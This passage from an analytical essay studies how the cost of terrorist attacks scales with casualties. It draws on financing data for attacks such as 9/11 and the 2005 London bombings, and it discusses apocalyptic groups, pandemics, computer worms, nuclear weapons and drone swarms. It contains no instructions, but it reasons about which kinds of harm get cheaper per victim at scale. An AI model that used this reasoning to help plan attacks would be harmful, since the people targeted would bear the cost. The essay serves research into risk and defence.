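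| London, 2005 | 52 | $14,000 to $15,000 | $270 to $290 |
| Mumbai, 2008 | over 170 | no settled figure | unknown |
| Paris, 2015 | 130 | no settled figure | unknown |

Among the smaller attacks, cost is a poor guide to deaths. London and Madrid cost similar sums, but Madrid killed nearly four times as many people. September 2001 cost far more than the others and killed far more people. Comparing it with London gives a β of a little over 0.8, as before. Comparing it with the embassy bombings gives 1.5 if the bombings cost $10,000, and about 0.9 if they cost the UN's upper limit. The choice between two estimates for one attack therefore determines whether cost appears to rise more slowly than deaths or much faster. Oftedal also notes that published estimates seldom come with an explanation of how they were calculated.

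Ten attackers killed over 170 people in Mumbai, but others paid for most of what made the attack possible. Gwern points out that the attackers had extensive state support, with arms, training and live advice during the attack from handlers in Pakistan. Counting only the small cell's own spending could therefore make the attack look much cheaper than it was.

### The attacks that are missing from the list

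A list of famous attacks contains almost no failures. In June 2007 a cell based in Britain, including several doctors, tried to set off car bombs in London and then attacked Glasgow airport. Oftedal estimates that they spent $14,000 to $16,000, about as much as the London bombers of July 2005, but the only person who died was one of the attackers. Counting the two plots together roughly doubles the cost per death of the 2005 bombings. Attacks would look more expensive in any table like the one above if it included the plots that cost as much and killed nobody.

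Oftedal's sample, which includes such plots, covers the 40 best-documented of 110 cells that planned attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. About three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000, and half cost between $1,000 and $10,000. Only three cost more than $20,000: the Madrid bombings, a foiled plot against a Christmas market in Strasbourg, and a campaign of separate bombings in France. For foiled plots, Oftedal counted only what the cell had spent before the police stopped it, so the figures understate what those plots would have cost if completed.

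Of the 19 cells that financed themselves, 53% carried out their attacks, compared with 21% of those that received some money from outside. The self-financed cells needed 1.9 attempts per completed attack and the others 4.8. Oftedal suggests that cells with outside support had links to known terrorists that the police could trace, and that they tended to be larger and to plan more complicated attacks. The outside money itself probably did not cause the failures. None of the three plots that cost more than $20,000 was self-financed, while six of the seven that cost under $1,000 were. More ambitious plots therefore cost more per attempt and also failed more often, so the cost per completed attack rose faster than the cost per attempt.

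Lack of money can also stop a small group, even when the sums would look trivial to a government. In nearly a third of the cases, Oftedal found explicit references to a cell or its members being short of cash. One man said he had agreed to carry a bomb for al-Qaeda only because it paid for a flight home that he could not otherwise afford. In the Philippines, documents seized in 2006 showed that the group Jemaah Islamiyah had dropped plans for larger attacks in Manila for lack of funds.

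### September 2001 in years and organisation

Measured in money per death, the 2001 attacks are the strongest counterexample to the claim that an attack's cost rises faster than its damage. Al-Qaeda was also far from its financial limit. Roth and colleagues found that the hijackers spent their money mainly on flight training, travel and living expenses, and returned about $26,000 in the days before the attack. Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the 9/11 Commission staff's conclusion that al-Qaeda could easily have replaced any source of funds that dried up.

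The 9/11 plot took a long time to prepare. *Facilitating Disaster*, a declassified CIA paper, dates the first spending to roughly two years before the attacks, on travel and meetings while the plot was still taking shape. Nineteen hijackers had to stay committed through training and months abroad, and in Woo's model, a cell that large has almost no chance against present-day policing.

The plot also relied on an organisation that already existed. The estimate of $400,000 to $500,000 leaves out the Afghan camps where al-Qaeda selected and trained the hijackers. The 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* counts only the extra cost of training these particular men, because the camps existed independently of the plot. This correctly measures what the attack cost al-Qaeda, but it understates the cost to somebody starting from nothing, who would have to build something like the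 camps first.

Al-Qaeda cost about $30 million a year to run before the attacks, according to the CIA. Roth and colleagues report that about $20 million of that went to the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan and gave al-Qaeda a safe haven in return.

| What counts as part of the cost | Total | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|
| The plot alone | $400,000 to $500,000 | $130 to $170 |
| Two years of al-Qaeda's budget, without payments to the Taliban | about $20 million | about $6,700 |
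| Two years of al-Qaeda's whole budget | about $60 million | about $20,000 |

The last two rows overstate the cost of one attack, because the same money also paid for other operations, fighters for the Taliban and support for jihadists' families, but they are useful as upper limits. Comparing the whole budget with London's $15,000 raises β from 0.84 to about 2. However, the $15,000 is too low for this comparison, since European cells also used training camps and propaganda that larger organisations had paid for. The true β for a newcomer lies between 0.84 and about 2, and for an organisation with the camps already running it is close to 0.84.

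Gwern calls the attack's success accidental, so luck may have made it look cheaper than it was. If the same plan would on average have killed a tenth as many people, its expected cost was about $1,500 per death, more than double that of any other attack in the table.

Al-Qaeda's history after the 2001 attacks is better evidence than what they cost. The United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power, and al-Qaeda lost its camps and most of its central control. By 2004, intelligence analysts tentatively put its budget at a few million dollars a year. That would have paid for several plots on the scale of 2001, and the UN's monitoring team still believed that the leadership intended to organise further spectacular attacks. Al-Qaeda has not carried out another on that scale. Its desire seems to have changed little and it still had enough money, so the loss of a safe base and an organisation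 is a more plausible reason. Better airport security and intelligence work also contributed, and these too made large attacks harder. One group's history can't show how common this is.

### Groups that want to end civilisation

Al-Qaeda wanted to change the world's politics, which required people to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, examine the much rarer attackers who seek human extinction or the worldwide collapse of civilisation. They call these attackers "a small and distinct subset of terrorists", with Aum as the main example. They argue that such groups' ambitions have historically far exceeded their abilities, and that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause harm on this scale in the near to medium term.

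They consider it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private system of belief. But one person would find it much harder than a group to act on that wish, and in most cases all the members of a group would have to share it. That usually requires an ideology, and few ideologies lead people to want human extinction.

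Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that could motivate an attempt to destroy humanity. Some religious and cult movements believe that the corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it, though most are content to wait for others to destroy it. Some extreme environmentalists see humanity as a disease of the planet. One small group of them, RISE, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The third ideology is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the moral theory that reducing suffering matters above all. Someone who holds it could conclude that ending all life would be a kindness, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

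The need for accomplices therefore makes such attacks rarer in two ways. It adds the risk of leaks that Woo describes, and it rules out nearly everyone who wants to carry out such an attack, because they are unlikely to find anyone who shares their aim. If one person in a million wanted to end civilisation, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide, but one of them who sounded out ten acquaintances at random would have only a one in 100,000 chance of finding another. Real recruits are not random. Aum, for example, attracted its followers first and radicalised some of them later. Even so, most of its members knew nothing about the weapons, which means that far fewer of them shared the aim than the faith.

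If large attacks need many people, difficulty and lack of motive are partly the same obstacle, because every extra participant must be both useful and willing. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect advances such as AI and rapid prototyping to lower the barriers considerably. A tool that let one person do the work of ten would make an attack easier and remove the need for the other nine to agree. Existing groups might make little use of it if, as Jenkins first thought, mass death does not serve their aims. Solitary people with extreme aims would gain the most, and they hardly appear in the historical record because they have so far been able to do so little.

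## Is a campaign of many small attacks the cheaper option?

With β = 1.5, a hundred attacks that each kill one person together cost a tenth as much as a single attack that kills a hundred, but only if the hundredth small attack costs no more than the first. That depends on whether one group carries out all the attacks or many unconnected people carry out one each.

### One group attacking repeatedly

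The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that a group could keep up a series of small attacks for long. In a 1991 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Thomas C. Schelling on why international terrorism is so rare*, he conjectured that quite ordinary people may be able to carry out a single act, but that a sustained campaign may need more people and organisation than could survive in most target countries. Any secret group risks defectors and infiltrators, and even asking for money gives somebody a chance to inform. Schelling also suggested a feedback effect in which people with brains or money see little point in contributing because few attempts succeed, so fewer capable people try.

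Woo puts the risk that police stop a lone plotter at 0.26. As a rough guide, if a team runs that risk before every attack, it completes ten in a row with probability 0.74^10, or about 5%. On average it completes 0.74/0.26, or 2.8, attacks before the police catch it. In Woo's model, a single plot with ten members also has a 5% chance of success, because it too faces ten independent risks.

The risk of capture is unlikely to stay constant. Woo argues that successful attacks are "not Poissonian", meaning that one attack affects the chance of the next, because governments respond to each one by protecting likely targets, hiring security staff and recruiting informants. Suppose the risk starts at 0.26 and rises by five percentage points after each completed attack.

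| Attacks completed in a row | Probability if the risk stays at 0.26 | Probability if the risk rises by 0.05 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 55% | 51% |
| 3 | 41% | 33% |
| 5 | 22% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% |

The five-point rise is invented, but the responses Woo describes were large. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, the United States arrested 1,200 Muslim and Arab non-citizens, and over five years the FBI conducted more than half a million interviews with Arabs and Muslims. After the London bombings of 2005, Britain created new offences, such as preparing for terrorism, and gave MI5 and the London police more money. These figures measure effort, so they don't show how much harder the next attack became. Nearly all the people the FBI interviewed must have had nothing to do with a plot.

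Government pressure also eases with time. In an essay in *25 Years After 9/11* (Clarke and Broekaert, 2026), Don Rassler quotes Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, who compared the history of jihadist terrorism to a sine wave. Groups become dangerous, governments weaken them, and then governments look away.

A campaign can continue after captures if the organisation can replace the people it loses. If the risk of capture stays at 0.26 per attempt, ten completed attacks take 13.5 attempts on average and a hundred take 135, so cost rises in proportion to the number of attacks. Cost rises faster than that if each attack makes the next one riskier, as Woo argues, or if the organisation becomes easier to find as it grows, as Schelling argues.

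Losing teams also reduces the savings from reusing their preparation. In the earlier example, preparing a team cost 50 units and each death cost one more, so a single team could carry out a hundred small attacks for 150 units if the police never caught it. At a capture risk of 0.26, the organisation needs about 35 teams, and the hundred attacks cost about 1,900 units. If a single attack that kills a hundred people also costs 150 units per attempt, the small attacks are cheaper only if the large plot has less than about an 8% chance of escaping the police. In Woo's model, a nine-person cell has roughly that chance of escaping.

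Clauset and Gleditsch found something close to the opposite of Schelling's feedback effect. In their account, attacks lead to growth, which leads to more attacks, so organisations attack more often as they gain experience. But groups that the police destroyed after one or two attacks contribute little to the later part of that pattern. Their data are also worldwide, whereas Schelling was writing about groups operating in the countries they wanted to attack.

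Recent figures suggest that location explains much of the difference. According to the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, dissident factions of the Colombian rebel group FARC carried out 283 attacks in 2025, killing 125 people, while Islamic State's West African branch carried out 92 in Nigeria, killing 384. Both operate where the state is weak, and 98% of deaths from terrorism since 2007 occurred in countries involved in a conflict. In Western countries, by contrast, the institute could attribute less than 20% of the 53 attacks in 2025 to any group.

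The Irish Republican Army and ETA were exceptions, and kept up campaigns in rich European countries for decades. Both had local supporters and could shelter across a border, so Schelling's limit is probably weaker for groups with local support.

### Many people attacking once each

Al-Qaeda's leaders began openly advocating small attacks. In November 2010 its Yemeni branch announced a "strategy of a thousand cuts" after the authorities in Dubai and Britain intercepted explosives it had sent on cargo planes. Taipei Times (2010) reported the group's claims that the operation had cost $4,200 and was meant to cause economic damage, not mass casualties. The plot's failure gave the group an obvious reason to deny that it had sought mass casualties. In 2013 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who had succeeded bin Laden, called for attacks by one or a few people to make the United States spend more on security,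 according to IBTimes UK's *Al-Qaida Leader Zawahiri Calls for Small-scale Attacks on US Soil*. Islamic State later made such appeals a central part of its online propaganda.

Attackers may have adopted the new strategy more because large attacks were difficult than because they preferred small ones. RMS attributes the rise of lone attackers and pairs to more intrusive surveillance, and al-Qaeda adopted the strategy after losing its Afghan camps.

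When strangers act separately, arresting one doesn't expose the others. Each pays for his own preparation, so ten attacks cost about ten times as much as one, unless the response to earlier attacks makes later ones harder. The organisation that calls for the attacks pays almost nothing, because spreading propaganda to a million people costs little more than spreading it to a thousand. But its appeal, like Herley's phishing emails, can reach an enormous audience and produce very little. The organisation can't control how many people respond, when they act, or how competent they are.

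Deaths from terrorism in the West peaked at 194 in 2016, and the number of attacks peaked at 176 the following year, when Islamic State's propaganda was most prominent. By 2025 there were 70% fewer attacks, although the appeals for them had not stopped. Islamic State had lost its territory by then, and the number of volunteers probably depends on whether a movement seems to be winning. Just over 10% of the 1,449 attacks in the West since 2007 had religious motives, or about eight a year. Those attacks killed 527 people, an average of three or four each, but an organised team killed 130 of them in Paris in 2015.

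All 1,449 attacks killed 990 people in total, about a third of the toll of September 11, 2001. At the same average number of deaths per attack, it would take about 4,400 attacks to match that toll, or more than eighty years at the 2025 rate.

The annual death toll from scattered attacks also varies in ways nobody planned, and seems to depend mostly on how one or two of them turn out. Attacks in the West went from 52 in 2024 to 53 in 2025, but deaths rose from about 15 to 57. A father and son killed 15 of the 57 in a single shooting in Sydney.

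The people who respond often make poor recruits. From 2022 to 2025, the authorities foiled 97% of plots involving a minor, compared with 68% of those involving only adults. Leaving aside plots that failed for other reasons, about one in 33 plots involving a minor went ahead, compared with about one in three adult-only plots. In 2024, teenagers were involved in nearly two thirds of arrests linked to Islamic State in Europe. An organisation that selected its own operatives could turn such people away.

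Working alone does seem to help those who get as far as an attack. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) reports that lone attackers carried out 93% of fatal attacks in the West over the past five years and were three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more. Woo's estimates point in the same direction, though unrecorded failures probably exaggerate the gap in the briefing, as they do in the American plot data.

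### Several attacks at once

A group can avoid part of the response that Woo describes by carrying out several attacks on the same day, before the police can react. Even an hour between attacks can give people time to respond. On 11 September 2001, passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought the hijackers, and the plane crashed in a field. The disadvantage of simultaneous attacks is that they involve more people, and every part of the operation has to stay secret at the same time.

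About a quarter of the attacks in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2007 were part of coordinated operations, in which the same group carried out more than one attack in the same country on the same day using the same method. Between 1998 and 2005, a coordinated operation killed about 45% more people on average than a single attack, after allowing for differences in region, year, type of attack and the group responsible. Since a coordinated operation has at least two parts, each part killed on average at least a quarter fewer people than a single attack.

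If a two-part operation costs twice as much as a single attack and kills 45% more people, β is about 1.9. If the parts share planners and training, the second costs less than the first. The operation would cost less per victim than a single attack if its total cost were less than 1.45 times as high. Nobody has measured this cost, so the data show only that deaths rise less than proportionally with the number of attacks.

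Coordinated operations also seem to succeed more often than single attacks, though this depends on what counts as success. Judged by their most successful part, they do much better, partly because they have more than one chance. Judged by the average of their parts, they have a smaller advantage, which disappears in one of two statistical models. Some of the advantage may also come from organisations giving their most capable people the hardest operations. Neither comparison includes all the coordinated plots that police broke up in secret, which are the ones Woo's argument is about.

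### What a larger attack achieves

The comparison so far treats every death as equally valuable to the attacker. An organisation that wants political effect may accept a higher cost per victim if one large attack changes more than many small ones. Suppose the effect of an attack rises as D^θ, where D is the number of deaths. The effect per unit of cost is then

D^θ / D^β = D^(θ−β)

If an attack's cost grows as its damage to the power β, and its effect as its damage to the power θ, larger attacks are the better use of resources whenever θ is greater than β, even if cost rises faster than damage. With β = 1.5 and θ = 1.7, an attack that kills 100 people costs 1,000 times as much as one that kills one person but has about 2,500 times the effect.

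The American response to September 2001 suggests that θ can be very high. In Clarke and Broekaert's volume, Daniel Byman recounts that American efforts in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars. Even $2 trillion would be four million dollars for every dollar al-Qaeda spent on the attacks. The Yemeni branch's $4,200 operation would have had to provoke about $17 billion in spending to match that ratio. Glasgow airport spent £4 million on security in the year after the 2007 attack there, or roughly $500 for every dollar the cell had spent. The true ratio was higher, because that figure leaves out the British government's spending, but it was hardly in the millions.

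The American figure should be discounted too, because Iraq had no part in the attacks and another government might not have invaded it. Severe attacks also don't always provoke a strong reaction. The massacre near Camp Speicher killed about as many people as the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which set off a regional war, but it drew far less attention abroad.

Small attacks sometimes have a large effect. In the autumn of 2002, two men shot dead ten people around Washington over several weeks. According to a count cited in a Washington Times opinion column (2010), major newspapers ran 19% more stories about the shootings that October than about bin Laden in September 2001. The comparison overstates the relative attention the shootings received, because bin Laden was only one part of the coverage of the September 11 attacks, and newspapers had less than three weeks to cover them that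 month. Still, the two men held the country's attention for weeks, until the police caught them.

Al-Qaeda's "thousand cuts" strategy has had no comparable effect. Clarke and Broekaert write that jihadist terrorism has become a lower priority in the West, even though the movement remains strong in Africa and Asia. Zawahiri wanted small attacks to drive up American security spending indefinitely, but the volume's contributors worry that governments now spend too little.

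The effects of a large attack can also harm the attacker. Shapiro, in *Terrorist Decision-Making*, calls the decision to carry out the September 2001 attacks the most obvious example of a self-defeating operation. The attacks provoked the strongest military power in the world, and al-Qaeda lost its haven in Afghanistan. But Ali Soufan's preface to *25 Years After 9/11* puts al-Qaeda's strength in 2001 at about 400 men under arms, and cites a current American estimate of 15,000 to 28,000. Byman adds that the invasion of Iraq gave rise to the group that became Islamic State.

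The payoff of a large attack therefore depends heavily on how the victim's government responds. A restrained response would lower θ without changing the cost of the attack, so some organisations would have less reason to pay for a large one.

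## Which kinds of harm get cheaper per victim as they grow?

Many small attacks can be cheaper than one large attack only because each further victim requires more from the attacker, such as another person, another weapon or another risk of arrest. But harms that spread by themselves, such as contagious diseases and computer worms, require no more work after release, so nearly all the attacker's cost comes before the first victim. In the formula C = D^β, β is then close to zero.

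### Where the two curves cross

Suppose an ordinary attack that kills D people costs D^1.4 units, and another method costs a flat 100,000 units however many people it kills. They cost the same when

D^1.4 = 100,000, or D = 100,000^(1/1.4) ≈ 3,700

| Deaths | Cost of an ordinary attack | Cost per death, ordinary attack | Cost per death, flat-cost method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 630 | 6 | 1,000 |
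| 1,000 | 15,800 | 16 | 100 |
| 3,700 | 100,000 | 27 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 398,000 | 40 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 100 | 1 |

Ordinary attacks would be cheaper up to about 3,700 deaths, and the flat-cost method beyond that. Every attack on record, even that of September 2001, falls below that size, where cost rises steeply, so the record would look the same whether or not a flat-cost method existed. The numbers are invented, but the problem is general, because we can learn little from past attacks about costs at sizes that nobody has reached.

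The crossing point is F^(1/β), where F is the flat cost. If F falls tenfold, the crossing point drops from 3,700 deaths to about 720. If every cost falls tenfold, the crossing point doesn't move, but more people can afford to reach it. An attacker with 50,000 units can kill about 2,300 people in an ordinary attack. Halving all costs raises that to 3,700 and also lets the attacker afford the flat-cost method, whose death toll doesn't depend on money. A gradual fall in costs can therefore cause a sudden jump in the possible damage.

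The smallest attacks stay competitive for longer only in theory. A hundred thousand attacks that kill one person each would also cost 100,000 units in total, but no group could run such a campaign, since terrorists worldwide carried out fewer than 3,000 attacks in 2025.

### Diseases that pass from person to person

With a contagious disease, the attacker pays for expertise and preparation, and infected people then spread the disease. R is the average number of people each patient infects. If R stays at 2, one case leads to about 2,000 cases after ten rounds of infection and about 2 million after twenty. If R is 0.8, a hundred cases lead to only about 500 in total before the outbreak dies out. The cost per victim therefore falls with scale only while R is above 1. R depends on how many people are immune, how they behave and how quickly health authorities respond, so the attacker has little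 control over the final toll.

The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Natural disasters have killed far more, and the Black Death killed between 75 and 200 million. For several reasons, this record is poor evidence that small groups could not come anywhere near the toll of a pandemic.

Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so the letters could harm only those exposed to their contents. The low tail exponent for chemical and biological attacks has the same limitation, since the largest attack in the data used a gas, which does not spread from person to person either. The number of people with relevant training has also grown, and technology keeps reducing the knowledge and resources needed for such an attack.

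The attackers might also differ from terrorists with political aims. Someone who believes the planet would be better off without humans might want a pandemic but see an attack that killed a thousand people as pointless suffering. Such a person would never appear in a record of small attacks, however serious their intention.

Sceptics reply that skill is still scarce and most attempts fail. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed even though the group had scientists and money. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, points out that attackers also have to make, store and distribute a biological weapon. Trials that gave laboratory novices AI help have not yet established how fast the need for skill is falling.

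Failure raises the crossing point but doesn't change the shape of the curve. If the flat-cost method works one time in fifty, each success costs 5 million units instead of 100,000, and the crossing point rises to about 61,000 deaths, still far below the toll of a severe pandemic. The sceptics' argument therefore gives more reason to expect very few capable attempts than to expect that deaths on this scale would cost more per victim. Aum's failure supports their argument better than the five deaths of 2001 do, though Aum had the tools of the early 1990s.

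### Software that copies itself

Two computer worms in 2017 came closest to the flat-cost case. In May, WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days and demanded a ransom for each. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had discovered and kept for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw in April, so the makers of WannaCry didn't have to pay for the discovery. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion, but the attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom.

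NotPetya followed in June. It used the same flaw, but it also stole passwords, and these let it reach computers whose owners had already fixed the flaw. It started in Ukraine, through an update to a widely used accounting program, and spread to multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Even if the attackers had spent $10 million, they would have done $1,000 of damage for every dollar they spent.

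The spread of both worms was limited. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, so the worm could infect only computers without it. A security researcher stopped most of its spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before running.

Both worms are stronger evidence of financial harm than of deaths. British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments because of WannaCry, but neither worm is known to have killed many people. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so the two cases don't show that a small group could do the same unaided, although the leak of the NSA's tool made a government's work available to anyone.

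Slow patching keeps this kind of attack cheap. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They argue that many companies have escaped attack so far because most attacks need skilled people at several steps, and vulnerable companies outnumber the attackers who could exploit them.

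In the formula C(D) = F + cD, c is close to zero for a worm and high for an attack that needs a person's time for each victim. If AI does that person's work, c falls and the costs of ordinary break-ins start to resemble those of worms, even if the software can't copy itself.

### One flaw in many systems

Attacks on a weakness that many systems share, such as a flaw in a popular program, also cost less per victim as they grow, because the attacker has to find the weakness only once.

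Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and transactions private, may be the most widely shared part. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports an NSA statement that critical infrastructure and almost every other part of modern technology depend on it. On 5 December 2026 two AI companies, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, announced jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed, and they are in the underlying mathematics, not in one company's program.

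Both companies said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, and US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The findings do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The companies told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also moved up their own systems' switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

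Without details of the methods, outsiders can't tell how much computing each use of the weaknesses would take. If breaking one encrypted connection takes a great deal of computing, the cost still rises with the number of victims, and attackers would probably save the method for valuable targets. If it takes very little, the cost barely rises as the number of victims grows.

Replacing the cryptography limits the damage but takes time. The NSA advised agencies to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. New cryptography cannot protect data they have already copied.

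Backups also limit how far damage spreads through a network, because other parts can take over the work of those that fail. *The Rise of Complex Terrorism*, published in Foreign Policy soon after September 2001, argues that tightly connected networks can turn a small disturbance into a disproportionately large one, but its main example points the other way. The attack on the World Trade Center destroyed offices and communications equipment, but many financial firms had alternative sites ready, and NASDAQ officials later said that they could have restarted trading within hours.

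### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons also have a very high fixed cost and a low cost for each additional victim, but they do not spread by themselves. The American wartime programme that built the first ones cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, according to *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023). Its two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945. That is roughly $95,000 to $180,000 per death, at least 500 times the cost per death of the September 2001 attacks.

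Later weapons cost much less because the government had already paid for the research and the factories. Nielsen cites an estimate that one American bomb, about 80 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars. After adjusting for inflation, that is roughly one two-thousandth of what the wartime programme cost.

The fixed cost of nuclear weapons has kept them in the hands of states, and no terrorist group has ever built one. Much of the physics has been public for decades, but a weapon also needs special material. Nobody knows an easy way to make that material, and an international treaty controls its distribution. Getting it is therefore a choke point, a step that an attacker cannot avoid and that others can watch. Software has no equivalent, because anyone can copy a worm for free.

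### Would autonomous drones make killing scale?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that drones could become weapons of mass destruction once they no longer need people to operate them. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he explained scalability as being able to do a thousand times as much with a thousand times as much hardware. If a person has to supervise each attack, a large attack needs a large force. If no supervision is needed, an attacker could buy a few hundred thousand small drones and kill the population of a city. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) similarly defines a weapon as scalable if having many more of it is enough to increase its impact.

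Russell's definition of scalability is weaker than Herley's, which requires extra victims to cost almost nothing. For Russell, an attack is scalable if doubling the damage only doubles the cost, which makes β equal to 1. That would still be a large change if attacks by people have a β of 1.4. With 10,000 units, an attacker could kill about 720 people at a β of 1.4 and 10,000 at a β of 1. But drones would not have the flat cost of a contagious disease, because each drone would have a price.

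The 2017 video *Slaughterbots* shows terrorists using swarms of tiny drones to commit massacres. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), dismissed the scenario as "very much science fiction" in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017). According to Mind Matters (2018), he objected to four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

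Two of these objections concern the cost of scale. Buying, storing, moving and launching thousands of drones takes people and suspicious purchases, which expose large plots. Defenders can also build more defences as the number of drones grows. Scharre accepts that states could deploy huge swarms. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) cites his earlier suggestion that militaries might one day deploy billions of drones.

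Zachary Kallenborn, Russell's fellow guest on the podcast, agreed that scale was the main danger and said that limited autonomy had so far restricted it, because people cannot manage very large numbers of drones at once. He also said that drones that share information can share mistakes, so one drone's error could spread to ten thousand others. In the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus doubted that small autonomous weapons are on a par with weapons of mass destruction.

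The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence on attacks that use many drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones. President Zelensky said the operation took about eighteen months to prepare and used as many operators as drones. On one night that September, Russia launched about 800 drones at Ukraine. The Ukrainian air force reported stopping about nine in ten, and fewer than ten people died.

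Both cases support Scharre on logistics and defences, though neither closely resembles the attack that Russell fears. Ukraine targeted aircraft, many of Russia's drones were decoys or aimed at infrastructure, and Ukraine has some of the world's most practised air defences. An undefended crowd would be far more vulnerable.

Fishman, who has a commercial interest in AI safety services, said in March 2026 that autonomous force was "still a work in progress". He expects terrorists to use AI-assisted drones within a few years, mainly in small, targeted attacks. Autonomy could bring β closer to 1 by removing operators, but there is little evidence so far that it would push β below 1.

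### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Drones are one case of a wider problem, because defenders rarely stand still while attackers grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. In their model of software flaws, a system has N undiscovered flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender misses. If the attacker's effort is enough to find A flaws and the defender's is enough to find D (here the defender's effort, not deaths), with neither larger than N, the expected number of usable flaws is

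A × (N − D)/N

The results for a system with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides are:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because two people who each find a few flaws will rarely find the same ones. Later the defender benefits, having already found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They found the same pattern in a model of invasions, where small defending armies leave gaps along a border that an attacker can exploit and large ones can cover all of it.

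The pattern depends on whether the defender can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a warship could cover them all against missiles, because its own interceptors would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, an average of two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and twenty get through when a hundred face a hundred. The attacker's gains keep growing as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible but far from certain that defensive drones could fill the airspace around a target and reduce those gains again.

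Murphy and Stone objected that many organisations never make the investment the software model assumes. With 100 flaws, an attacker who finds 80 can use 16 of them if the defender also finds 80, but 72 if the defender finds only 10. Cheaper AI tools would then help careful companies and endanger careless ones. An open letter from AI companies and others in August 2026 was more hopeful, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Its signatories expected more AI-run attacks, but also a "defenders' window" in which AI could help repair weaknesses that had built up over years.

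Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and terrorism to future work. Defenders have one advantage against disease because they do not have to protect everyone. If each case would infect R other people on average when nobody is immune, an outbreak starts to shrink once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, which is half if R is 2 and 80% if R is 5. But a new disease can spread through many rounds of infection before anybody has a vaccine.

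### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the flat-cost case to its extreme. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". In his definition, which Nielsen quotes, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have very varied motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

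Bostrom illustrated the danger with a thought experiment about "easy nukes", in which people discover a simple way to make nuclear weapons. F would fall to what one person can afford, and the choke point that has kept these weapons in the hands of states would disappear.

Suppose again that 8,000 people worldwide want to end civilisation. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of succeeding alone, the expected number of successes would be 0.8 a year, and the chance of at least one that year would be 55%. If each needed several willing accomplices, the chance would be close to zero, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether one person could do the work.

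Nielsen regards the hypothesis as an open question and contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear. One argument for a friendly world is that if an easy route to catastrophe existed, it would probably have occurred naturally already. Nielsen answers that natural processes search at random, whereas people who understand a subject can search deliberately. He adds that danger depends on the state of society as well as the laws of nature. Whether a germ could cause a pandemic, for example, depends partly on people's existing immunity, so a society can become more or less vulnerable to the same technology.

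## Does AI lower the cost of scale?

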